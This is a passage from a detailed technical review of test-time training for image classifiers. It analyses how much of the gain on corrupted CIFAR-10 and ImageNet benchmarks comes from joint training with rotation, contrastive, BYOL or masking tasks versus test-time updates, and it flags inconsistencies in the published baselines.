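The main results are for level 5, with group normalization in every network. Batch normalization gave different results, and the online version did not work with it. Sun and colleagues report each corruption separately, so the averages in this table are calculated from their figures for the 15 corruptions.

| | CIFAR-10 clean error (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | ImageNet clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
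|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 8.9 | 34.6 | 68.9 | 13.4 |
| Joint training | 8.1 | 33.3 | 69.1 | 14.4 |
| Test-time training, standard | 7.9 | 31.0 | 69.0 | 16.4 |
| Test-time training, online | 8.2 | 20.4 | 68.8 | 33.7 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the standard version's error is 3.7 points lower than the plain baseline's. Joint training accounts for 1.3 of those points, or 37%, and updating accounts for the rest. On ImageNet-C, joint training accounts for 1.0 of 2.9 points, or 34%. Comparing the standard version only with the plain baseline would therefore overstate the updates' contribution by about 50%.

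For the online version, joint training matters much less. It supplies 9% of the total gain on CIFAR-10-C and 5% on ImageNet-C.

The standard version beats joint training on all 15 corruptions in both benchmarks, but by small amounts. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduces error by between 0.4 points (brightness) and 4.4 points (pixelation). The online version's gains are larger but vary more. On pixelation in CIFAR-10-C, it lowers the error from joint training's 51.6% to 18.1%. On Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, it raises accuracy from 2.1% to 26.3%. But on glass blur in ImageNet-C, its accuracy is 6.6%, the same as the plain baseline's, even after 50,000 images.

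Adversarial Logit Pairing, which keeps the network fixed at test time, had an average error of 30.0% on the same CIFAR-10-C images, a point lower than the standard version of test-time training. But its error was 64.8% on fog and 73.6% on contrast, so it would be a poor choice for most purposes.

### The split at lower severities

Joint training's share of the gain is larger on easier images. These averages are also calculated from Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results:

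| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline's error (%) | 8.9 | 15.5 | 22.4 | 34.6 |
| Reduction from joint training (points) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Further reduction from standard updates (points) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Joint training's share of the total (%) | 80 | 61 | 30 | 37 |

The gain from joint training is around one point whether or not the images are corrupted, while the gain from updating grows steadily with severity. This fits the idea that joint training makes the network a slightly better classifier overall, and that updating mainly corrects for the change in the images. The figure of "about a third" therefore applies to the most severe corruptions. On mild ones, most of the standard version's advantage over the plain baseline comes from joint training.

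Sun and colleagues write that both versions always improve on the plain baseline, but their appendix has a few exceptions. On motion blur at level 3, the error was 18.6% for the plain baseline, 20.8% for joint training and 19.1% for the standard version. Joint training raised the error here, and updating removed most of the increase. *CTA* (2025) describes gradient interference, in which the two tasks pull the shared layers in conflicting directions, as a known problem with joint training. That might explain the motion blur result, though nobody seems to have checked.

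### Why the online version is a different comparison

The standard version takes ten steps on a single unlabelled image, then discards the updates. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the updates, so by the end of a CIFAR-10-C test it has taken 10,000 steps on images that all have the same corruption at the same severity. On ImageNet-C, it has taken 50,000. *script_test.py* restarts from the original network for each corruption, so the online version is never tested on fog after adapting to noise.

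The online version's advantage over joint training comes both from updating the model and from having many examples of the test corruption. Joint training has none of these examples, and the standard version has only the image it is about to classify. The online version is a fair test for a camera with a permanently dirty lens, but not for a website that receives unrelated photographs from thousands of users. Sun and colleagues state on their project page that the online version also assumes the images come from the same distribution shift or from one that changes smoothly.

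The online score also depends on how long the test lasts. On the ImageNet-C corruptions that Sun and colleagues plotted, accuracy had risen considerably after 10,000 images and was still rising at the end. The reported score is an average over the whole test, including the early images, so a longer test would probably have given a higher score with the same network and method.

When a user's images share a corruption, the online version is the better choice. It needs a tenth of the computation, and its gain over joint training on ImageNet-C is about ten times as large.

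### Noise that increases during the test

To test the online version without assuming that the corruption stays constant, Sun and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 images whose noise slowly increased from level 1 to level 5. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation rose from 0.04 to 0.10 over 10,000 images, an average of 0.000006 per image. All methods made more errors as the noise grew, but the online version's error rose more slowly than joint training's on all three kinds of noise.

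This shows that the online version can adapt to a gradual change in noise strength. The type of noise stayed the same throughout, so the test gives little evidence of how it handles sudden changes or streams that mix corruptions, where updates from one corruption might reduce accuracy on the next.

### A comparison with domain adaptation

Unsupervised domain adaptation, an older approach to the same problem, trains on labelled images from the original source and unlabelled images from the new one. Sun and colleagues compared the online version of test-time training with UDA-SS, a domain adaptation method that also uses rotation prediction. They gave UDA-SS the entire unlabelled test set in advance. The online version learns only from the current image and those before it, so it always has less information.

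The online version still had lower error than UDA-SS on 13 of the 15 corruptions at level 5 of CIFAR-10-C, with an average of 20.4% against 22.6%. UDA-SS did much better on impulse noise (20.8% against 30.6%) and somewhat better on contrast (11.6% against 15.6%).

Sun and colleagues attribute the result to UDA-SS needing features that work on both clean and corrupted images, whereas the online version can forget features useful only for clean images, because no more clean images will come. This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also differ in how they train, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Testing the online version on a stream that returns to clean images halfway through would show how much it had forgotten.

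### New photographs and video frames

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 new images, collected in the same way as the original CIFAR-10 test set. People do equally well on both sets, but classifiers have about twice the error rate on the new one. Sun and colleagues reported an error of 17.4% for the plain baseline, 16.7% for joint training and 15.9% for the standard version of test-time training. Joint training therefore corrected 14 more images than the baseline, and test-time training a further 16, which are too few to say much about how much each method contributes. It is still interesting that updating the model at test time helped at all, since nobody can see or describe the shift between the two sets.

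In the video tests, the ImageNet networks sorted single frames from 1,109 short clips into 30 classes. Accuracy was 62.7% for the plain baseline, 63.5% for joint training, 63.8% for standard test-time training and 64.3% for the online version. Joint training accounted for most of the standard version's gain over the baseline, and the test-time updates added only about three correct frames.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, Sun and colleagues shrank the frames that show one of seven CIFAR-10 classes.

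| Accuracy (%) | Plain baseline | Joint training | Standard version | Online version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 66.7 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Dog | 14.7 | 15.5 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| Cat | 52.0 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Bird | 35.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Horse | 42.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Airplane | 67.9 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Car | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 |

Updating helped most on ships and dogs, though the ship figures are consistent with six correct answers out of nine before updating and seven after, so that gain could be a single frame. Updating had no effect on airplanes, and Sun and colleagues looked at the frames to find out why. Most had black bars at the sides. A quarter turn moves the bars to the top and bottom, so a network can recognise the turn from the bars alone. When an airplane is in the open sky, even a person often can't tell which way up the picture is.

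The rotation task was therefore too easy on some images and impossible on others. When the network already predicts the rotation with confidence, the loss is close to zero and the update hardly changes the network. When the image contains no clue to its rotation, the update is based on a signal unrelated to the object. Sun and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary task has to be well defined and non-trivial on the test images. Updating also made no difference on cars, a result they don't discuss.

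The online version was only 0.2 points ahead of the standard version on these seven classes, compared with more than 10 points on CIFAR-10-C. The frames come from different videos and don't share one corruption, so training on earlier frames probably helps little with later ones. There were also far fewer frames than there are images in CIFAR-10-C.

### Two accounts of what the updates do

In his dissertation, *Test-Time Training*, Sun (2023) describes two intuitions about why the method works. The first is that a test image is a very small sample from the test distribution, and training on it gives the network some information about the new conditions. The second is that a network that adapts to one image doesn't have to be good at all the others, so it can use its whole capacity for that image.

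If the first explanation is right, updating should help only when the test images differ from the training images, and using more test images should help more. If the second is right, updating should help even when the test and training images don't differ, and adapting to one image at a time should work best.

The corruption results favour the first intuition, since the online version performs far better than the standard one. Updates also did not improve accuracy on clean ImageNet images. The main result here in favour of the second intuition is a gain of 0.2 points on clean CIFAR-10 images, which is small, though Sun and colleagues found it consistently over repeated trials. Sun agrees that most of the evidence supports the first intuition but believes the second, partly because later work on video and robotics found benefits from forgetting. He describes the understanding of even the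 basic algorithm as "only intuitive at best".

### An example with two linear layers

Neither intuition explains why lowering the rotation loss should lower the classification loss, which is a different function with a different label. Sun and colleagues first study this question in a model small enough to solve by hand.

The model multiplies an input $x$ by a shared matrix $A$ to get features $Ax$. The main branch predicts a number $v^\top Ax$ and the auxiliary branch predicts $w^\top Ax$. The correct values are $y_1$ and $y_2$, and each task's loss is half the squared error. One step of test-time training changes the shared matrix to

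$$A'=A+\eta\,(y_2-w^\top Ax)\,w x^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step uses $y_2$, which a program can generate from the input, but not $y_1$.

Suppose that $x=1$, the features are $(1,1)$, $v=(1,1)$, and $w=(1,0)$. The main prediction is 2 and the auxiliary prediction is 1. If the correct values are 3 and 2, both predictions are too low by 1, and both losses are 0.5. With $\eta=0.1$, a gradient step on the auxiliary loss raises the first feature to 1.1. The main prediction becomes 2.1, and the main loss falls to 0.405, even though the step does not use the main label.

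With $\eta=1$, the main prediction would be exactly 3 and the main loss zero. In general, the learning rate that achieves this is

$$\eta^*=\frac{y_1-v^\top Ax}{(y_2-w^\top Ax)\;v^\top w\;x^\top x}.$$

$\eta^*$ depends on $y_1$, so it can't be computed at test time. But if $\eta^*$ is positive, any smaller positive learning rate also reduces the main loss. Too large a step can do harm. With $\eta=3$, for example, the main prediction would be 5 and the loss 2.

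$\eta^*$ is positive if both predictions are wrong in the same direction and $v^\top w>0$, meaning that the two branches use the features in a similar way. If the correct auxiliary value in the example were 0 instead of 2, the auxiliary prediction would be too high while the main one was too low. The same small step would lower the first feature to 0.9 and the main prediction to 1.9, and the main loss would rise to 0.605.

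### The theorem on correlated gradients

The condition in the example is a special case of the two losses' gradients having a positive inner product, $\langle\nabla l_m,\nabla l_s\rangle > 0$. The inner product is the sum, over all parameters, of the product of the two losses' slopes. When it is positive, a small enough gradient descent step on the rotation loss also lowers the classification loss.

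Theorem 1 of Sun and colleagues says how small the step has to be. It makes three assumptions that must hold for every image and label:

- The main loss is differentiable and convex in the parameters $\theta$, so its graph is bowl-shaped and has no separate dips.
- The main loss is $\beta$-smooth, so its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance that the parameters move.
- Neither loss has a gradient longer than $G$.

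Let the learning rate be $\eta=\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ for some positive $\epsilon$. Then for every image and label with

$$\langle\nabla l_m(x,y;\theta),\nabla l_s(x;\theta)\rangle>\epsilon,$$

one step of test-time training reduces the main loss:

$$l_m\big(x,y;\theta-\eta\nabla l_s(x;\theta)\big)<l_m(x,y;\theta).$$

The core of the proof is a standard bound for smooth functions:

$$l_m(\theta-\eta\nabla l_s)\le l_m(\theta)-\eta\langle\nabla l_m,\nabla l_s\rangle+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|\nabla l_s\|^2.$$

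With the chosen learning rate, the middle term lowers the loss by more than $\epsilon^2/(\beta G^2)$, and the last term adds back at most half that amount. The main loss therefore falls by more than $\epsilon^2/(2\beta G^2)$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, $\beta=10$ and $G=1$, the learning rate is 0.01 and the main loss falls by more than 0.0005.

The published proof goes on to use convexity, but this shorter argument doesn't need it, so the non-convex losses of deep networks are not the main obstacle to applying the theorem. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows $\beta$ or $G$ for a real network, and many common networks aren't smooth in this sense. The experiments simply used a learning rate of 0.001. The guarantee also covers only one step, after which the gradients are different, while the standard version takes ten steps and the online version takes thousands. Lowering the loss also may not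 correct a wrong prediction.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the theorem as a local sufficient condition and notes that there is still no universal guarantee for test-time adaptation. The condition also cannot be checked at test time, because computing the gradient of the classification loss requires the missing label.

### What the measured correlations show

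Sun and colleagues had the labels for CIFAR-10-C, so they could measure the inner product of the gradients in their real network. They averaged it over each of the 75 test sets, one for every corruption and severity, and compared it with the improvement in test error from updating. Updating helped more on test sets where the gradients agreed more, with a correlation of 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version.

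They take this as evidence that gradient correlation determines how well test-time training works in deep networks too. But the inner product depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. On badly corrupted images, both losses tend to be high, which usually makes the gradients long, and there are also more errors to correct. The difficulty of the images alone could therefore produce much of the correlation between the inner product and the improvement.

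The published results allow a rough check of this. Across the same 75 test sets, the jointly trained model's error has a correlation of 0.90 with how much standard test-time training reduces that error. The difficulty of a test set therefore predicts the improvement almost as well as the inner product of the gradients does, although the 0.90 may be slightly inflated because the improvement is calculated from the same error. A better test of the explanation would divide the inner product by the lengths of the gradients, so that it measures only their agreement in direction.

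The correlations also describe whole test sets, while the theorem is about individual images. Updating may help on some images in a set and hurt on others.

*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studied Tent, which adapts a classifier without an auxiliary task, and measured how well its update signal agrees with the main task. The agreement was positive on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each. When images close together in the test stream were strongly related, the agreement turned negative and Tent's accuracy collapsed. Sun and colleagues shuffled the test images before running the online version of test-time training, so their results don't show how it would perform on such a stream.

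## Why the gain from joint training depends on the implementation

Joint training lowered average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 4.6 points for Hendrycks and colleagues, but by only 1.3 points in the main results of Sun and colleagues. Both groups trained a residual network to classify images and predict rotations, but most of their other choices differed. When Sun and colleagues switched to batch normalization, which Hendrycks and colleagues had also used, their average gain disappeared.

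### Two versions of one method

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 40-2 Wide ResNet | ResNet-26, about a quarter of the size |
| Normalization | Batch | Group (batch in one appendix test) |
| Where the branches split | After the third and last group of layers | After the second group |
| Rotated copies per image | Four | Unclear |
| Weight of the rotation loss | Not given for this experiment | Equal to the classification loss |
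| Learning rate | Starts at 0.1, falls along a cosine curve | Ends at 0.001 |
| Corruptions averaged | 19 | 15 |
| Severities averaged | All five | Level 5 in the main results |

Sun and colleagues describe their baseline as an improved implementation of the earlier method. They had changed the architecture to help test-time training and wanted joint training to have the same benefit. This makes their comparison of test-time training with joint training fair, but their baseline therefore doesn't replicate the 2019 experiment.

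It is unclear how many rotated copies of each image Sun and colleagues used in training. They write that the task rotates an image by one of the four angles, which could mean one random rotation per image. torch-ttt's *Source code for torch_ttt.engine.ttt_engine*, an independent reimplementation, makes all four copies. A comment in it refers to the "expand case" in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR code, so their code probably has another option, but the comment doesn't show which one they used for training.

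Sun and colleagues' rotation branch has the same layers as their classification branch, apart from the output size, while the default branch in the torch-ttt reimplementation has just two small convolutional layers or three small fully connected ones. The user also chooses where to attach the branch and how much weight to give the rotation loss, so two people using torch-ttt for joint training could get quite different networks.

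### The earlier split

Splitting the network earlier lets each branch's last group of layers specialise in one task. Sun and colleagues report that their split "consistently gives about 0.5% - 1% improvement", but they give no table and don't describe the test.

This effect is small compared with an average error of 20 or 30%, but joint training gained only 1.3 points at level 5 with group normalization, and between 0.6 and 0.9 points at levels 1 to 3. If the estimate applies to the same kind of error, a late split could cancel most of the gain. The choice of split can't affect the plain baseline, which has no second branch.

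### Batch normalization removes the average gain

Sun and colleagues also trained their ResNet-26 with batch normalization and tested it at level 5 of CIFAR-10-C. Averaging their figures over the 15 corruptions gives an error of 46.5% for the plain baseline and 46.6% for joint training. Joint training did worse on eight corruptions and better on seven. On clean images, it lowered the error slightly, from 7.9% to 7.5%.

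| Reduction in error from joint training (points) | Hendrycks and colleagues, batch, all levels | Sun and colleagues, batch, level 5 | Sun and colleagues, group, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.6 | −6.8 | 1.1 |
| Shot noise | 8.9 | −6.8 | 1.9 |
| Glass blur | 11.4 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| Frost | 4.2 | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| Contrast | 8.9 | 10.6 | −0.3 |
| Average of all corruptions | 4.6 | −0.1 | 1.3 |

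The average of −0.1 combines large changes in both directions. The three noise corruptions got worse by 5.5 points on average, and the other 12 improved by 1.3, mostly because of contrast. Joint training doesn't consistently improve on the plain baseline in these results, although Sun and colleagues write in their main text that it does.

The choice of normalization affected robustness far more than joint training did. Replacing batch normalization with group normalization lowered the plain baseline's average error by 11.9 points, about nine times the reduction from adding joint training to a model with group normalization. The switch reduced error on every corruption except brightness, but raised error on clean images by a point. Sun and colleagues mention the improvement only as an interesting note, since it has little to do with their method.

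The clearest example is the contrast corruption, which shrinks the spread of pixel values. Batch normalization uses fixed statistics from training, so the signals stay much too small. Group normalization uses the image's own spread and can undo much of the shrinkage. This probably explains why the plain baseline's error on contrast was 69.2% with batch normalization and 25.0% with group normalization.

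This may also explain the contrast row of the table. Joint training helped a lot on contrast in both networks with batch normalization but not at all in the one with group normalization, which the corruption harmed much less even without joint training.

### Test-time training with batch normalization

With batch normalization, the standard version of test-time training lowered the average error by 10.7 points, from 46.6% to 35.9%, compared with 2.3 points with group normalization. But 35.9% is still worse than the 34.6% that the plain baseline reached with group normalization. Much of the 10.7-point gain therefore probably came from correcting errors that group normalization mostly avoids.

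The two gains also come from slightly different procedures. Sun and colleagues first tried keeping batch normalization layers fixed during updates, but this left fewer shared parameters to adjust and reduced the benefit. For the published results, they instead updated only on images with a high rotation loss, hoping that a large improvement would outweigh the inaccurate batch statistics. Some of the gain may come from the normalization statistics adapting to the test images, which can help without any auxiliary task.

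A poor control can make a test-time method look better than it is. On Gaussian noise, test-time training had an error of 47.9%, compared with 70.7% for joint training and 63.9% for the plain baseline. Its error was 22.8 points lower than joint training's, but 6.8 of those points only reverse the harm from joint training, which leaves a gain of 16.0 points over the plain baseline. Without the plain baseline, a reader would attribute all 22.8 points to the test-time updates.

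### What could explain the opposite results on noise

Both groups used batch normalization in the experiments that disagree about Gaussian noise, so the type of normalization can't explain the conflict by itself. The split point seems to have too small an effect to explain it, if it changes the results by at most one percentage point. Sun and colleagues report the effects of only these two differences, which they tested on their own network.

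Severity alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results, even though one is for level 5 and the other is an average over all levels. If Hendrycks and colleagues' network had also got 6.8 points worse at level 5, it would have had to improve by (5 × 11.6 + 6.8)/4 = 16.2 points on average at the other four levels to reach an average improvement of 11.6 points. In Sun and colleagues' results with group normalization, the gain on Gaussian noise is between 0.7 and 2.0 points at every level, including level 5.

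That leaves several differences that neither paper tests separately:

- The Wide ResNet is about four times as large, and may have more capacity to learn both tasks.
- The rotation loss may have had a different weight, since Hendrycks and colleagues varied it between experiments.
- The groups may have used different numbers of rotated copies, and they probably used different learning-rate schedules.
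- The result may vary by chance from one training run to the next.

The number of rotated copies could matter more with batch normalization than with group normalization. If upright and rotated images share a batch, the rotated ones change the mean and standard deviation used to normalize the upright ones. Even if they pass through the network separately, as in torch-ttt, both can contribute to the fixed statistics that the network uses after training. The classifier then normalizes upright test images with statistics that come largely from rotated ones. Group normalization normalizes each image separately, so it has neither problem. This interaction is plausible, but the published results don't show whether it had any effect.

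The difference could also be due to chance. At 6.8 points, or 680 of the 10,000 test images, it is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. It could still come from the training runs, because each network starts from different random parameters and sees the images in a different order. Neither group reports how much the error on noise varies between runs.

### An error of 28.6% or 23.1%

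At a reviewer's request, Sun and colleagues added a direct comparison to the final version of their paper. They report an average error over all corruptions and severities of 22.8% for their jointly trained network and 28.6% for that of Hendrycks and colleagues. The 22.8% matches their detailed results, but the 28.6% conflicts with the 2019 paper, which reports an accuracy of 76.9%, or an error of 23.1%.

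The two averages cover different corruptions, 15 for Sun and colleagues and 19 for Hendrycks and colleagues, but this can't account for the difference. If the error was 23.1% over all 19 corruptions and 28.6% over the standard 15, then the error on the remaining four would be

$$\frac{19\times 23.1-15\times 28.6}{4}\approx 2.5\%.$$

The same network misclassified 4.5% of clean images, so it would have had to classify images with speckle noise or mud on the lens more accurately than clean ones.

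The 28.6% might instead be the plain baseline's error on the standard 15 corruptions. Its error over all 19 was 27.7%, so its error on the other four would be about 24%, which is quite possible. This is only a guess, and 28.6% would be a little high, since the same type of network had an error of 26.9% on the standard 15 in *AugMix*.

Sun and colleagues cite the 2019 paper's chart of results by corruption, with the remark "provided by the authors", so Hendrycks and colleagues may have sent them the numbers behind the bars. An early draft doesn't seem to be the source, because the one Hendrycks and colleagues posted in October 2019 also gives 76.9%. The discrepancy remains unexplained. The conference reviews of the paper don't mention 28.6%, and neither does the description of the code repository *ss ood* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019), which lists only "some code" for the paper.

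The choice of baseline figure matters because Sun and colleagues use the comparison to argue that their two changes, group normalization and the earlier split, more than make up for using a network a quarter of the size. With the published figure, their lead shrinks from 5.8 points to 0.3, and the different lists of corruptions could easily produce a larger difference than that. Their network's error still rises less from clean to corrupted images, by 14.7 points compared with 18.6 for the Wide ResNet, although it starts from a higher clean error of 8.1%.

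Sun and colleagues also cite the wrong paper for joint training. They credit the method to Hendrycks but cite *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, which has nearly the same title as the correct paper but is about networks that first learn from other data. The correct paper is the next entry in their reference list, under an earlier title. In one place, they also attribute the architecture to a 2018 paper on incorrect training labels. Anyone who follows these references to find the original settings will find a different method.

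### When a joint-training result can be reused

Copying a joint-training error rate from another paper can reverse a conclusion if the implementations differ. Suppose a researcher trains an ordinary ResNet-26 with group normalization and gets an error of 34.6% at level 5. This network has no auxiliary task, yet it appears to beat joint training by 12 points when compared with Sun and colleagues' batch normalization result. It is 1.3 points worse than their joint-training result with group normalization.

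When a test-time method starts from a jointly trained network, the researcher can use that network without updates as the control. For other methods, the researcher has to train a control with the same architecture, normalization and augmentation, and test it on the same corruptions and severities. Training each network until it stops improving makes more sense than matching the number of passes through the training data, which can be unfair. Sun and colleagues' network, for example, needed half as many passes with batch normalization as with group normalization.

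A joint-training result should also be compared with the same network trained without the auxiliary task. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a low error comes from predicting rotations or from a better network. To make the result reproducible, the paper should give the layer where the network branches for the two tasks, the weight of the rotation loss and the number of rotated copies. It should also list the error for each corruption. When the gain is only about a point, several training runs are needed to show that it isn't chance.

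## Joint training with contrastive, masking and other auxiliary tasks

Rotation prediction is too easy on some photographs and impossible on others, so later researchers tried other auxiliary tasks. Accuracy after test-time updates rose greatly. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from joint training, because several papers' main tables leave out the jointly trained network without updates. When researchers tested that network, its results varied widely. With one task it scored almost 10 points above a classifier trained on class labels alone, and with another it was the worst of three fixed networks.

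### Matching two views of the same image

In 2021, Liu, Kothari and colleagues, in *TTT++*, replaced rotation prediction with *contrastive learning*. A program makes two altered views of every image in a batch, for example with different crops and colours. The network learns to give similar outputs for two views of the same image and dissimilar outputs for views of different images. For a view $i$ whose partner is $j$, the loss is

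$$L_s=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $h$ is the output of the auxiliary branch, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two outputs that point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. A batch of two images gives four views. If a view has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 and 0.3 with the two views of the other image, the loss at $\tau=0.5$ is 0.41. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be 1.10.

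Liu and colleagues chose this task because features learned from it transfer well to classification. They also derived a formula for how much the relation between the two tasks matters. It describes an extreme case, in which updating has gone on for so long that the features contain no more information about the class $y_m$ than the auxiliary label $y_s$ does. If the test features still have the same overall distribution as the training features, the accuracy is

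$$\sum_{y_s}P(y_s)\sum_{y_m}P(y_m\mid y_s)^2.$$

With two classes and an auxiliary label that agrees with the class 90% of the time, this is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. With 60% agreement, it is 52%, barely better than guessing.

For rotation prediction on CIFAR-10, the formula gives 10%, because a program rotates every image in all four ways, so the rotation contains no information about the class. Sun and colleagues' updates improved accuracy, so a few small steps evidently stay far from this extreme. The formula also doesn't show that contrastive learning is better, because that task has no fixed set of labels to put into it.

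### When updating makes a classifier worse

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a small artificial problem. The main task was to identify which of two interlocking crescents a point belonged to, and the auxiliary task was to identify which side of a straight line it lay on. A small network learned both tasks with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then shifted and rotated all the points and updated the network on the auxiliary task. In one severe case, the updates moved the network's boundary between the crescents further from its correct position.

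This can happen because many different changes to the shared layers improve performance on the auxiliary task. Some of them also shift the features so that the classification branch, which stays fixed, misclassifies the image.

Their remedy is to keep the test features close to the training features. After training, a program stores the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features. During testing, it computes the same statistics, $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$, on test images and adds a penalty to the auxiliary loss:

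$$L_f=\|\mu-\mu'\|^2+\|\Sigma-\Sigma'\|_F^2.$$

TTT++ combines contrastive updates with this penalty, which it applies to both the shared features and the auxiliary branch's output. In the severe case with the crescents, feature alignment raised accuracy from 50% to 93%. Across 150 versions of the problem, ordinary updates also worked well when the shift was mild but quickly became less effective as it grew.

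Estimating a covariance matrix takes many images, especially with 100 classes, so the program can keep a queue of features from recent batches. On CIFAR-100-C with level-5 fog, alignment with batches of 64 images gave an error of 40.3%. Keeping the features of 16 such batches reduced it to 36.0%.

Their main results are for a ResNet-50:

| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1 | 12.1 |
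| New batch normalization statistics only | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| Joint training with rotation, then updates | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Feature alignment only | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| Joint training with contrastive task, then updates | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| TTT++ | 9.8 | 9.5 |

The table has no row labelled as a jointly trained network without updates during testing. Liu and colleagues describe the network in the first row only as the model from the training domain, so it could have been trained with or without the auxiliary task. The contrastive task beats rotation by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, but readers can't tell from the table whether it produced a better network during training or better updates during testing.

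Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C may come from recomputing the batch normalization statistics on the test images rather than from either task. This step removes 13.4 of the 19.3 points between the first and last rows. It makes results worse on CIFAR-10.1, which has new photographs without added corruptions, so it can't explain the contrastive task's gain of 2.4 points there. Joint training could explain part of that gain, since it accounted for nearly half of the improvement in Sun and colleagues' test on the same images.

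Liu and colleagues' published code first trains a network on classification, then fine-tunes it on both tasks together. Testing this jointly trained network before any test-time updates would have provided the missing control with little extra work.

### A large gain from joint training and none from updates

*MT3* does include this control, for a related task called BYOL. The network again receives two views of an image, but it uses one to predict the output that a slowly changing copy of itself gives for the other. BYOL doesn't need other images for comparison, so it also works with a single test image. The experiment used a 26-layer residual network with group normalization, much like Sun and colleagues' network, and averaged the results of three training runs.

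| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, level 5 (%) | Rotation (Sun and colleagues) | BYOL (*MT3*) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only, fixed | 65.4 | 64.3 |
| Joint training, fixed | 66.7 | 74.0 |
| Joint training, then updates | 69.0 | 73.5 |

Joint training with BYOL raised accuracy by 9.7 points over the plain baseline, and updating then lowered it by half a point. That drop is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the updates clearly didn't help. Taking ten steps instead of one lowered accuracy further.

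The 9.7-point gain isn't all due to BYOL. The jointly trained network was trained on images with added blur, Gaussian noise and colour changes, while the plain baseline was trained only on cropped and mirrored ones. Accuracy rose by 21.8 points on Gaussian noise, 20.0 on shot noise and 16.6 on defocus blur, but fell slightly on fog and motion blur. This pattern looks more like an effect of the augmentation than of better object representations. *MT3* doesn't include a classifier trained with the same augmentation but without BYOL, which would have separated the two effects.

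*MT3* proposes a method that prepares the network for its test-time updates. Each training step first takes a BYOL step on a small batch, then adjusts the starting parameters so that the updated network classifies well. Accuracy was 71.4% before the test-time update and 75.6% after it. The update adds 4.2 points to this network, but the gain over ordinary joint training is only 1.6 points, because preparing for the update made the starting network worse. On CIFAR-100-C, the method reached 40.3%, compared with 39.4% for fixed joint training.

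*MT3* also reports a 6.6-point lead over Sun and colleagues' test-time training. The fixed network with BYOL accounts for 5.0 of those points.

### Filling in hidden parts of an image

*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses a *masked autoencoder*, which learns to reconstruct missing parts of an image. The autoencoder splits the image into patches, typically 196, and hides 75% of them. An encoder turns the visible patches into features, from which a decoder predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values.

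They started from a large vision transformer that had already learned this task on ImageNet, and needed to add a classification branch. They tried three ways to train it:

- Frozen encoder (*probing*): only the new branch learns from the class labels.
- Fine-tuning: the encoder and the new branch both learn from the class labels, and training on reconstruction stops.
- Joint training: the encoder learns classification and reconstruction together.

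The averages below are calculated from their level-5 results for each corruption.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-C, level 5 (%) | All 15 corruptions | Three noises | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, fixed | 26.9 | 6.2 | 39.9 |
| Frozen encoder, fixed | 32.1 | 17.9 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed | 34.4 | 23.2 | 32.4 |
| Frozen encoder, then updates | 43.3 | 32.0 | 50.7 |

Joint training performed worst of the three fixed networks. It beat the frozen encoder only on elastic transformation and defocus blur, and the three noise corruptions account for nearly half of its overall deficit. This may be due more to the difficulty of training than to the idea of joint training itself. Gandelsman and colleagues write that joint training also did worse on clean images "to the best of our ability", and they leave open the possibility of a better training recipe. They also don't include a transformer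 trained on class labels alone, so these results don't show whether joint training with masking is better or worse than that baseline.

Fine-tuning gave the best fixed network, but Gandelsman and colleagues chose the frozen encoder for test-time training. A fine-tuned encoder specialises in recognition, so updating it on reconstruction makes it lose features that the classification branch relies on. With a frozen encoder, the branch is trained only on features learned for reconstruction, so it doesn't rely on recognition-specific features that could be lost. Freezing the encoder also reduces the compute needed for training, which adjusts 86 million parameters instead of at least 306 million.

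For each test image, the program updates the network for 20 steps on batches of 128 differently masked copies, classifies the unmasked image, and then resets the network. Accuracy rises from 32.1% to 43.3%. Both figures come from the same trained network, so the 11.2-point gain is due to updating. The updated network is also 8.8 points more accurate than the fine-tuned network, which is the best of those that are not updated.

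Sun and colleagues' standard updates with rotation prediction gained 2.0 points on the same benchmark. Masking also helped on classes that people usually photograph from above, where rotation updates hurt performance. But the two networks are very different, so the task may not explain the whole difference between 2.0 and 11.2 points.

The paper uses the name "Joint Train" for two different models. In the main chart it refers to Sun and colleagues' rotation network, and in the table of training methods it refers to the masked autoencoder.

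### Losses that pull in different directions

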